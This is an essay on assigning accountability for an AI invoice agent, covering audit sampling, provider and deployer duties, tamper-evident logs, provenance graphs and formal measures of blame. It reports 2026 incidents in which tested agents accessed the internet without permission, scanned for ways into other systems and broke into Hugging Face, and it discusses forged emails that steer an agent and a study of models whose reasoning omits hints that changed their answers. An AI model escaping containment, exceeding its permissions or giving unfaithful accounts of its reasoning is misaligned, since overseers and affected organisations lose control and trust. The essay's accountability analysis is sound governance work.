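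Auditors may find an agent awkward to test. They can often check a fixed payment limit once and rely on it until somebody changes it, because software applies the limit the same way every time. They test a person's judgment by examining a sample of decisions. An agent that decides whether an invoice looks right is software, but its decisions also need sampling. If it gets 2% of invoices wrong, a sample of 25 will contain no errors about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). A new model version also makes the old sample much less informative.

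The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, describes who should do this checking in its three lines model, last substantially revised in 2020. The first line runs the business and manages its risks. In this case, it is the finance department, including the clerk, the manager and the agent's work. The second line consists of specialists, such as the security and compliance teams, who advise and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board.

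An AI reviewer's place in the model depends on who controls it. If the finance department runs a second AI model to check the agent's payments, that reviewer belongs to the first line, because the manager who wants the invoices paid can also rewrite its instructions. Dykstra similarly says that an agent that proposes a change shouldn't control the approval policy or the logs that people use to judge it.

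### What monitoring can't do to an agent

Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem. The "agent" is usually an employee or contractor, so "worker" and "employer" are clearer here. The central difficulty is hidden action, meaning the employer can see the result but not how carefully the worker produced it.

Say that checking a batch of invoices properly costs the clerk effort that she values at $20. If she takes care, 98% of batches are free of errors, and if she doesn't, 90% are. A bonus of B for each error-free batch makes care worthwhile for her if

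0.98B − 20 ≥ 0.90B, so B ≥ $250

The company could use audits instead. If an audit catches carelessness with probability q, and getting caught costs her S, care is worthwhile if

qS ≥ 20

An audit that catches one careless batch in ten is enough to deter carelessness if the penalty S is at least $200, and a lost bonus or a bad reference could easily cost that much. Occasional checks are worth the money because the threat of an audit also improves the batches that nobody audits.

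For an AI agent, S is zero as far as anyone knows, so no amount of auditing satisfies the condition. Audits still find errors in the batches that are checked, but they give the agent no reason to take more care with the others. A company that replaces a clerk with an agent and keeps auditing one batch in ten therefore loses a protection it may not have known it had. But the agent may also have no equivalent of the $20. Its mistakes are more likely to come from a misunderstanding, a prompt injection or a habit from training than from a wish to save effort.

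| Tool | With a clerk | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Makes care worthwhile | No known effect |
| Lawsuit or fine | Deters, up to what she can pay | Agent owns nothing |
| Dismissal | Deters her and removes a bad worker | Only removes it |
| Tests before hiring | A few, and she knows about them | Thousands, on the exact version |
| Monitoring | Finds errors and deters | Finds errors |
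| Limits on what the worker can do | Useful | Carry much more of the weight |

The reward a developer uses in training is the closest thing an agent has to pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer rewards only what is easy to measure, workers neglect the rest. A developer faces a similar risk if it rewards an agent for finishing tasks but not for leaving contracts alone. The invoice company doesn't control that reward, but it can create incentives for the people around the agent, for instance by including the agent's errors in the finance manager's performance review or negotiating a refund from the provider when an agreed safeguard fails.

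### Testing Dykstra's four differences

Employers who delegate to people also rely on habits and institutions that took centuries to develop. Dykstra argues that software agents lack these, and lists four ways agents differ from people.

Inside a company, people are responsible by default for what they approve. A colleague who signs off on a change can face questions, testify or lose her job, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the company has arranged it. Towards outsiders, the company that deployed the agent is arguably responsible by default, but that doesn't identify a person within it. The default for people can also fail, as it did for the nuclear operators in Hirschhorn's study, so staff need a clear chart of responsibilities too.

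Dykstra's second difference is pace. Meetings, sign-offs and audits suit the speed at which people work, and an agent produces more than they can handle. Anthropic's approval experiment supports this, because testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen. But this looks like a difference of degree, since a busy purchasing department can also overwhelm a manager, and a company can slow an agent down with a daily limit.

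The argument about outsiders is stronger. An attacker has to deceive a colleague to manipulate them, but anyone who can affect an agent's inputs may be able to steer it. Fraudsters already trick accounts staff with forged emails, but a forgery that fools one clerk may not fool another, whereas a text that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others.

Finally, people signal the limits of what they know by hedging, admitting ignorance and asking for help, while AI systems, according to Dykstra, sound almost equally fluent whether or not they are right. The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic told NIST that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that people interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, so the extra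 pauses come mostly from Claude.

That is evidence against a constant level of confidence, but Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments. An agent could ask twice about date formats and then renew a contract without asking. A better test would hide twenty decisions that exceed the agent's authority among its normal work and count how many it refers to a person. The company should give the same test to a few clerks, because Dykstra's argument is conceptual and the comparison needs evidence about people too.

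### Model provider and deploying company

Most companies rent the model behind their agents, so some controls belong to the provider. OpenAI divides the duties by who runs the agent. If the company runs it on its own systems, it manages the credentials, access rules and environment, while the provider supplies the model and processes the data sent to it. If the provider runs the agent, the provider usually takes over the security of the service, including keeping customers isolated from one another, and must protect any credentials it stores. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data it can reach, what authority it has and when it needs approval.

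Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the tools, the environment, and the harness, which is the software and instructions around the model. For customers who run the agent's sandbox themselves, Anthropic's *Security model* uses this division to assign duties. Anthropic protects the queue that hands out work and keeps customers' sessions apart, while the customer secures the sandbox, its network connections, its keys and its logs. Anthropic also states what it can't do, such as detect that a customer's key has leaked or inspect the software in the sandbox.

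Some of these duties are easy to miss. A customer can attach a memory store to a session as "read-only", which prevents the agent from changing the original. But the agent may still be able to alter the working copy in the sandbox, and the customer is responsible for preventing later steps in the same session from reading an altered version.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make whoever runs a component responsible for securing it. OpenAI states in its guide that the deployer stays responsible for the outcome, while Anthropic stresses that security depends on choices by every party and describes training Claude to pause when a request is ambiguous. Both companies are AI providers, so they have an obvious interest in how responsibility is divided.

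Neither division handles the $1,200 renewal well, since no key leaked and no sandbox failed. Anthropic told NIST that its frameworks have no category for an agent that works properly but causes harm within its permissions. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident requires an event "without lawful authority", and an agent using access that its user granted arguably has that authority. OpenAI defines an agent incident more broadly, as a failure or misuse that causes, or plausibly could cause, an unauthorized effect. The renewal fits OpenAI's definition but perhaps not NIST's, so the definition a company chooses may determine whether its security team has to respond.

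Dividing responsibility between provider and customer can also leave people out. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, adds data owners to its framework for sharing responsibility, and warns that unclear boundaries delay fixes and hamper incident response. In the invoice case, whoever maintains the vendor records is a data owner. Errors in those records can cause the agent to make wrong payments, yet nobody in the RACI chart above is responsible for keeping them correct.

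### Missing owners in the 2026 incidents

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their agents had reached real organizations' systems during security tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the public accounts and finds that ownership was fragmented. Research teams, infrastructure teams, corporate security and outside companies each knew part of what was happening and made local decisions without a shared view of the incident.

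| Agents tested | Where the boundary failed | Duty that needed a clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Connecting warnings from separate runs and stopping them all |
| Anthropic's | An outside company's misconfigured test environment | Checking that the environment really was offline |
| Google's | A test by the outside evaluator Irregular, with unintended internet access | Authorizing access to a system before the agent logged in |

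In the OpenAI case, several teams evidently had the job of noticing problems, but it is unclear whether any of them had both the duty and the power to stop every related run. By May 26, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The evaluation continued even after monitoring detected a scan for ways into other systems on June 27. Responders later removed a compromised server and revoked credentials, but testing resumed before anyone had connected the warnings. In July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

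After its incidents, Anthropic reviewed its past tests but omitted some sessions, so it missed a fourth incident until September. Someone also has to be responsible for checking that a review is complete.

Raftari proposes four named owners for such tests. The AI provider would appoint one for the program, and the evaluator would appoint one for the environment. A security lead would check the containment and could stop the test, and an incident lead would preserve evidence, organize repairs and notify anyone affected. The allocation is sensible but untested, and much of the public evidence comes from the companies involved. The proposal does expose another gap in the invoice company's chart, which makes nobody responsible for telling a supplier if the agent posts that supplier's prices on the portal.

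### New guidance from Singapore and Microsoft

At the World Economic Forum on January 22, 2026, Singapore announced guidance for companies that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The first two steps in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* are to limit the risks at the outset and to make people "meaningfully accountable" by allocating responsibilities inside and outside the organization. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) lists the other two as technical controls throughout the agent's life, and training and transparency for its users. An invoice company could meet much of the accountability step with a good schedule and chart, if they also covered its provider.

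Microsoft has concentrated on the model's behaviour. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a 37-page draft that should guide its models from 2027, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Revell describes the code's aim as keeping people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

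A model that follows such a code should be easier to supervise, but the code can't replace a schedule. The invoice agent couldn't work out from a general commitment to human control which contracts the clerk or the finance manager may sign.

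## Records that show who did what on whose authority

The invoice company's RACI chart makes the finance manager accountable for contracts. Suppose the directors ask her about the second $1,200 renewal, which she approved while eleven other requests were waiting. The payment service has logged a payee, an amount and her approval. The directors can tell from this record that the payment followed the rules, but not why the agent proposed it or what she knew when she approved it.

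### A record of the renewal

A fuller record might contain the six entries below. If the company left one out, nobody could answer the question beside it.

| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | Clerk, "pay approved invoices", 9:02 | Had anyone asked for this work? |
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, run 318, with its model and instructions | Would today's agent do the same thing? |
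| Authority used | Finance manager's right to sign contracts up to $25,000 | Could anyone involved commit the company? |
| Inputs | Vendor's email, contract file, two competitors' price lists | Where did the urgency come from? |
| Approval | Finance manager, 16:47, with a copy of her screen | Did she know she had 30 more days? |
| Effect | $1,200 paid, service renewed for a year | What did the company take on, and can it cancel? |

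Companies are probably more likely to skip the copy of the screen than any other entry. Without it, an investigator who found the contract file among the inputs might assume that the manager had seen the 30-day clause. If the company kept the copy of the screen but not the inputs, the words "expires tonight" would look like the agent's own mistake, even if they came from a forged email.

Dykstra would also record the agent's assumptions, the alternatives it rejected and anything it was unsure about. For the renewal, the assumption matters most, because the agent assumed that the service would end when the contract did. But only the agent can supply these entries, so they are weaker evidence than a payment or an email.

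In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way. Engineers have had good methods for logging actions this way for decades, but logging intent is much harder.

### Signatures and shared logins

Non-repudiation means that someone who took an action can't credibly deny it later. It usually relies on a digital signature, which the manager's device computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed. Her signature should cover the payment details and the screen she saw. If it covered only "request 318 approved", someone could change the details of request 318 and the signature would still pass the check.

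A signature shows which key was used, but not who used it. If the clerk shares her login with the agent and one of that day's forty payments goes to a fraudster, an honest clerk can't prove that the agent made the payment, and a dishonest one can blame the agent for a payment she made herself. NIST considers shared credentials a particular problem for financial transactions and health information, where non-repudiation is a core requirement. An agent could also cause this problem by asking a user for a password. The Model Context Protocol lets agents request extra information from users during a task, although it warns against requesting passwords this way.

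The manager might lend out her signing key. *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) analyses a similar case, in which some actions need two people's signatures. One signer gives her key to the other, who uses it to fake her consent to a forbidden action. Künnemann, Garg and Backes hold both signers responsible, because either could have prevented the action by following the rules. If she had given the key to someone who never used it, she would have been reckless but wouldn't have caused anything.

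### Hash chains

Signatures protect single messages, but someone with access to the log could still delete an entry. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, compute a code for each log entry that also covers the entry before it:

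hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here s is the entry's sequence number, t its type and c its content, and ‖ joins them together. A short log of the renewal would be:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ 1 ‖ TASK ‖ H(clerk's request))
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ 2 ‖ INPUT ‖ H(vendor's email))
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ 3 ‖ APPROVAL ‖ H(screen and manager's signature))
h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ 4 ‖ PAYMENT ‖ H($1,200 to signing service))

If someone later replaces the vendor's email, h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and h₄. This alone gives little protection, because that person can recalculate all the codes. The company also has to sign the latest code from time to time and give it to an outsider, such as its auditor. Once the auditor holds a signed h₄, the company can't produce a different history that leads to the same code.

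A dishonest log keeper could still keep two logs. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a computer with ten units of storage to lend could promise eight to one client and five to another, and show each a log that omits the other's loan. In PeerReview, clients pass the signed codes they receive to witnesses, which are other computers that check whether all the codes fit a single chain.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true to begin with. A faulty weather station can report a light breeze as a gale and log that false report accurately. The mail server should therefore record which emails arrived, and the payment service should record the payments, so that the company needn't rely on the agent for either record.

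### Provenance graphs

A log shows the order of events, and a provenance graph shows which of them depended on which. Each tool call becomes a point in the graph, with links from the data it used and to the data it produced. For the renewal, the main links are:

- clerk's request → agent's run
- vendor's email, contract file and price lists → agent's summary
- agent's summary → manager's approval
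- manager's approval and agent's token → payment
- payment → one-year contract

An investigator who works backwards from the payment finds everyone who could have influenced it. If the company learns that an attacker had taken over the vendor's mailbox, it can work forwards from the email to find every decision the email might have affected. Booth and colleagues list this kind of tracking among their areas of interest and would also use it to decide what an agent may do next.

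Like integrity labels, the graph will usually overstate influence. The price lists get a link to the summary even if they made no difference to it. To test whether an input mattered, the company could rerun the agent without it and see whether the agent still proposes the renewal. This takes many runs, because the agent's output varies, and requires the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

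### Whom should the evidence blame?

In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a definition of when a system holds its participants accountable. Under their definition, a judge who examines the evidence after something has gone wrong must blame at least one party that misbehaved and must never blame an honest one. They tested protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions against this definition and found one of the protocols unusable in practice.

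The definition assumes that somebody has specified who deserves blame in each kind of failure. It also allows vague verdicts. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as logical formulas, in which dis(X) means that X misbehaved. With a shared login, the best available verdict may be

dis(clerk) ∨ dis(agent)

which means that at least one of them did. With separate logins, the judge could reach dis(agent) alone, which Graf and colleagues call individual accountability.

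Künnemann and colleagues do not treat breaking a rule as misbehaviour in itself, because it may do no harm. They blame a group if its members broke the rules, if the harm would still have happened had everyone else followed the rules, and if no smaller group meets both conditions. Two people who combine their halves of a secret are therefore jointly to blame, but if they attack separately, each is to blame alone. Their test leaves out intent and foreseeability, which a court would consider.

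They also prove that no interesting protocol can always reach the right verdict if rule-breakers can communicate in private. Suppose A attacks only when B sends the message "go". If nobody else sees the message, the evidence is the same as if A had acted alone. Even in a simpler dispute, where a supplier insists that its invoice was for $1,900 and the agent's log has $2,900, the judge can't tell whether the supplier or the agent is lying, though a signed invoice would settle it.

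When messages are private, Künnemann and colleagues settle for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, which blames A and leaves out B. This method never blames anyone who followed the rules, but it works badly for prompt injection. There, the attacker's email corresponds to the "go" message, and if the company hasn't kept that email, the simplest explanation is that the agent acted alone.

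Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, start from punishment. In their working definition, someone is accountable for following a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some chance that they are or could be punished. In the simplest version, punishment means that the violator can expect to end up worse off:

E[u | violation] < E[u | no violation]

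where u is how much the violator values the outcome. A fine after an investigation can achieve this, but so can the design of the system. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who misstate what an item is worth to them lose by it on average, even though nobody finds out. Accountability in this sense doesn't require anyone to identify the violator.

The definition assumes that the violator prefers some outcomes to others. No known penalty matters to the invoice agent, so even a complete log would not make it accountable in this sense.

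### Checking behaviour by replay

PeerReview keeps logs and also checks them for faults automatically. Witnesses fetch a computer's log, feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of its software, and compare the outputs. A mismatch proves a fault, and the witnesses "expose" the computer. If the computer doesn't answer, the network may just be slow, so they only "suspect" it until it responds.

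Haeberlen and colleagues prove that if a fault affects a correctly working computer, the working computers eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty computers involved, and that they never expose a working one. The proof assumes that the software is deterministic, that signatures and hashes are secure, that messages eventually arrive, and that each faulty computer has at least one honest witness. Full detection takes more resources as the system grows, which limited it to hundreds of computers. Systems that accept a small chance of missing a fault can be far larger. The method also can't help with irreversible damage, such as cash that a machine has already handed out.

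A company could check its payment service this way. The method suits the agent less well because the agent's output is partly random. Even if the company saved the random choices and replayed them, the reference copy would be the same model, so the copy would repeat a foolish renewal and the check would pass. Replay could still reveal that someone had secretly swapped the model.

### Did the deceived agent misbehave?

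Suppose a forged email persuades the agent to renew through a reseller without asking the manager. PeerReview would classify the agent's behavior as correct, because the reference copy would make the same payment after reading the same email, and the system cannot check whether an email is genuine.

For Künnemann and colleagues, whether the agent is to blame depends on how the company wrote the rules. If the agent only had to process suppliers' emails as its software dictates, it complied. If it had to obtain the manager's consent before any renewal, it broke that rule and caused the violation, and the deception is no excuse. The judge that Kuesters and colleagues imagine would draw the same distinction between following and breaking the protocol. Feigenbaum and colleagues treat whoever performed the forbidden act as the violator, so the agent would be a violator, though they would still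 need a way to punish it.

A rule about consent is more useful to a company than one about following the software. Under a consent rule, the company can record that the agent failed because of the forged email, and decide separately which person should have prevented the failure.

### The agent's explanation is weak evidence

If the directors asked the agent why it renewed, it might answer that the service was about to lapse and that invoices depended on it. That is plausible, but the agent would probably give the same answer if it had renewed because of the vendor's pressure.

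Experiments support Dykstra's warning about such explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by now, and a newer agent's explanations may be faithful more often. But a company can't tell whether a given explanation is faithful just by reading it.

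The company should still keep what the agent wrote. The summary on the manager's screen is excellent evidence of what the agent told her, even though it is weak evidence of why the agent wanted to renew. An explanation can also help an investigator find relevant emails or tool calls to check directly.

### Evidence linkage and invalidation latency

Dykstra proposes two tests of whether such records work in practice. The first, evidence linkage, checks whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to evidence they can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. The second, invalidation latency, measures how long the system takes to detect that something it relied on no longer holds.

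Neither has been used yet. Dykstra reports no measurements and leaves open how to make them, but the renewal suggests what they might involve. The manager's screen showed three claims: the service expires tonight, invoice processing depends on it, and renewal costs $1,200. The price and expiry date come from the contract file, but nothing supports the claim about invoices. So two of the three claims have evidence, though someone would still need to check for assumptions and a responsible person. The contract file also contains the 30-day clause, which contradicts the claim about tonight's expiry. A good linkage score wouldn't reveal this contradiction unless somebody opened the file.

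To test latency, Dykstra suggests that auditors change something, such as a tool's permissions or the agent's instructions, and check whether the system flags the affected claims and narrows the agent's authority. If the provider replaces the model at 9:00 on Monday and the company's system cuts the daily payment limit from $20,000 to $5,000 at 15:00 on Wednesday, the latency is 54 hours. In that time, an untested agent could have paid out $60,000. Auditors would also need to count false alarms, because a system could achieve low latency but be useless if it flagged every claim and cut the agent's authority after every small change.

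### Full records and privacy

The records used to answer the directors' questions also contain suppliers' bank details, employees' emails and confidential prices. They may show that the manager took four seconds to approve a contract. Recording that time provides good evidence about whether she made a real decision, but it is also surveillance of an employee.

The hash chain's formula uses H(c), not the content itself, so the company can delete an email, keep its code and still verify the chain. The company can no longer show what the email contained, but if the vendor produces a copy, anyone can check that it matches the code. Short entries need extra protection because someone could recover a deleted entry by hashing every possibility until one matches. There are only 500,000 possible payments up to $5,000, counted in cents, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. Adding a long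 random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided that the company deletes the number along with the entry.

Different readers also need different parts of the record. An auditor who checks payment limits needs the amounts but could receive codes in place of the emails. Dykstra would tell someone affected by a decision what the decision was and how to contest it, without revealing everything behind it. Graf and colleagues describe voting systems that can't publish all their evidence without endangering ballot secrecy, and instead show it to an auditor whom everyone else has to trust.

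Deleting records too early can protect the people at fault. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least, because evidence of a fault may surface late. For a one-year contract, the company should keep the manager's approval and the screen she saw at least until the contract ends and any dispute is over. It could delete most of the other emails the agent read that day much sooner.

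## Dividing responsibility for an outcome

Suppose the directors have the full record of the second renewal and learn that a competitor offered a better contract for less money. The vendor's email created the urgency, the agent left out the competitors and the 30-day clause, and the finance manager approved the renewal. The directors know what each party did, but they still have to decide how to divide responsibility for the mistake.

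"Responsibility" has several meanings here, which Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take from earlier work in philosophy and law:

- Role responsibility is a duty that someone assigned beforehand. The company's chart gives contracts to the finance manager.
- Causal responsibility depends on whose choices made a difference. The manager, the agent and the vendor may all have some.
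- Moral responsibility also depends on what an actor intended, knew and could have done instead.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, settles who must pay or face punishment, and courts have their own rules for it.

The manager has full role responsibility for contracts, however little she contributed to this one. Douer and Meyer give three reasons why a person's role responsibility can exceed her causal share. She may lack the authority to change anything, which is the double bind Woods describes. She may have the authority but be unable to follow what the system is doing. Or she may be free to overrule every recommendation but rarely change a result, because the system is usually right.

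Researchers have proposed numerical measures for the causal kind. Two of them give very different answers about the same manager.

### Counting the changes that make a choice decisive

A simple test of causation compares what happened with what would have happened without a person's action. If the manager had refused, the company would not have renewed, so her approval was a cause. The test fails when more people contribute than the outcome requires. If someone wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

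Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, count a choice as a cause if it would have decided the outcome in some suitably changed situation. They then measure how large a change that takes:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this choice alone. An actor whose choice was not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make any one vote decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and scores 1.

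For a payment with three approvers, the scores depend on the rule and on who approves:

| Approvals needed | Approvals given | Score of each person who approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | Three | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Two | Two | 1 | 2 |
| Three | Three | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, one colleague would have to refuse before an approver's own choice mattered, so N is 1. In the last row, any approver could have stopped the payment alone, so N is 0. The totals show that the scores are not shares of a fixed amount. If a bad payment that required all three approvals costs $12,000, the directors can't use the scores to decide how to split the loss.

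Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the scores to find weak points in a system, since a component that scores 1 can change the result alone. For approvals, a low score isn't always good, because under a two-of-three rule one careful manager can't stop a bad payment that the other two approve.

Responsibility scores can depend on what the modeller includes in the causal model. Suppose again that, in the first renewal, the vendor's email made the agent pay a day before the contract file would have led it to pay anyway. Under the simple test, the email has no responsibility. Chockler and Halpern discuss an equivalent case, in which one child's rock breaks a bottle just before another child's rock would have hit it. On their treatment, the email scores 1/2, because it becomes decisive if the agent never opens the contract file. But it scores 1 if the model includes a separate variable for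 whether the contract file led to a payment and allows that variable to stay at "no", its actual value. Chockler and Halpern find this scenario somewhat unreasonable, since the agent would have to read the file and inexplicably do nothing, and they allow modellers to exclude such scenarios.

The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another leaves 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They give each person a score of 1/2 and suggest adding weights so that the first scores more. The example doesn't quite work, because removing either pile would have saved the porch, so by their own definition both people score 1 with or without weights. Weights help only if either pile would have been enough to collapse the porch by itself.

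### Shares that add up

A company that wants to divide a loss needs shares that add up to a fixed total. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) work out how blameworthy a group is and then divide that blame among its members with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds over all the orders in which the group could have formed. They show that this is the only division with a certain set of desirable properties. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes responsibility to individual players when the results of their actions are partly random, a setting closer to that of AI agents.

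If shares of blame must add up to a fixed total, three approvers in identical positions each get a third of the group's blame, whether two approvals were needed or three. The directors can then divide the $12,000, but they can't tell from the shares whether any one approver could have prevented the loss.

Some outcomes also depend heavily on circumstances. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) divides responsibility between two causes and assigns the remainder to background factors, so the three shares add up to one. Nobody can observe how a particular case would have gone without one of the causes, so the method averages over the possibilities that fit the evidence. For the renewal, the remainder might include the coincidence that the contract expired on a day when the manager had eleven other requests.

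### Blame depends on what the actor knew

The manager's approval scores 1 because the contract needed it. That seems harsh if the agent kept the important facts from her. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that the actor should have expected before acting:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability × degree of responsibility)

In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

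Suppose the agent's summary led the manager to think there was a 10% chance that a better contract was available. Her blame for the bad contract is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If she had read the contract file and the price lists, she might have put the chance at 70%, and her blame for approving the contract anyway would have been 0.7. Once the competitor's offer is known, the probability is 1, and so is her blame if the directors judge her by what everybody knows now.

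The formula doesn't determine which of these states of knowledge to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame is 0 given what he knew, but a lawyer would argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient. If the company judges the manager only by what she knew, she can keep her blame low by never opening a contract file. If it judges her by what the file contained, it should also give her time to read the file.

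The agent had read the price lists, so the formula could assign more blame to it than to the manager, though only as the formula defines blame. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the available alternatives, both of which matter for moral responsibility. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their first measure.

### How much of the decision came from the person?

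Douer and Meyer object that the 1/(N + 1) formula applies to one known set of actions and assumes a world without chance. A designer who is deciding whether to put a person in the loop needs to know what she will contribute on average, over many decisions. Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If Z is the action finally taken and Y stands for everything in the automated part of the system, the person's responsibility is

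Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action taken once Y is known. In the full definition, Y includes the data the machine collected, its analysis and the action it selected. The score is 0 if these completely determine the action taken, and 1 if it is independent of them.

Suppose the agent recommends approval for half of the contracts and refusal for the other half, and the manager follows 95% of the recommendations of each kind. Half of the contracts are then approved, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

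−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

and her score is 0.29. Other habits give other scores:

| Recommendations she follows | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.29 |

The even split matters because knowing a recommendation that never varies removes no uncertainty. The invoice agent only ever asks the manager to approve things, so if the company records only its recommendation, even a manager who approves 95% of requests scores 1. To get a sensible figure, the company would also have to include what the agent had read and how it had assessed each contract.

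One objection to this score is that random behaviour scores high. A manager who ignores the agent and tosses a coin scores 1, the same as an expert who ignores it and investigates every contract. This is defensible if the score measures causation, because her coin toss determines the outcome. But Douer and Meyer also offer it as a measure of meaningful human involvement, and deciding by coin toss isn't meaningful involvement. Ordinary mistakes cause the same problem. A manager who tries to follow every recommendation but clicks the wrong button 5% of the time scores 0.29, the same as one who rejects the worst 5%.

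The opposite mistake is also possible. A manager who checks every decision, and whose agent is right 99% of the time, will overrule it once in a hundred decisions and score 0.08. A manager who reads nothing and overrules the agent by accident once in a hundred decisions gets the same score. The company could distinguish them by checking whether the decisions they overruled were bad.

### Judging a single decision

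Douer and Meyer's later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), partly answers the objection about randomness by proposing two scores for a single past decision. One measures how much of the information came from the person, and the other measures how reasonable her action was.

The first score compares three estimates: one based only on the machine's information, one based only on the person's, and one that properly combines both. The closer the combined estimate is to the machine's, the lower the person's score. In one example, a warning system raises an alarm, which alone would imply a 72% chance of a real problem. The person's observation alone implies only 1%. Together they imply 8%, so she contributed 79% of the information. She ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. Her decision was still reasonable, because it would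 be wrong only 8% of the time.

The second score compares the expected value U of what she did with that of her best option:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

The best option scores 1, and worse ones score less. Over many decisions, a manager who tosses a coin would often choose badly, and the low scores would reveal the problem. The test is weaker for a single decision, because a manager whose coin lands on the best option also scores 1. The score also depends on the units. A choice that is $200 worse than the best scores almost 0 if the company measures value in dollars, and 0.82 if it measures in thousands of dollars.

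If the finance manager knew only what the agent had shown her, her share of the information for the renewal was 0, and approving it was probably reasonable. Her responsibility was 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because the contract could not have gone ahead without her. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns only where the information came from. Both are useful to directors who want to prevent another bad renewal, because she could have stopped this one but had no information that would have led her to.

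### What people did and how responsible they felt

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors. Each saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so the students couldn't be sure which items were defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification. Students lost two points for missing a defect and one for rejecting a good item.

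Half of the students did an easy version of the task, in which a person working alone could get about 87% of items right, and half did a hard version, in which a person could get about 69% right. Every student worked through 100 items with a system that was 87% accurate and 100 with one that was 69% accurate. The researchers scored the last 50 items with each system. They compared each student's measured responsibility with that of someone who used all the information perfectly, and asked students to rate how much they felt they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

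| Student's task | System | Ideal responsibility | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The theory predicts three of the four cases fairly well. In the second row, students with the hard task overrated themselves and overruled a system that was much better than they were. They would have done better by following the light every time. A high score for human responsibility therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, and a company that set its managers a target for that score might get more bad decisions.

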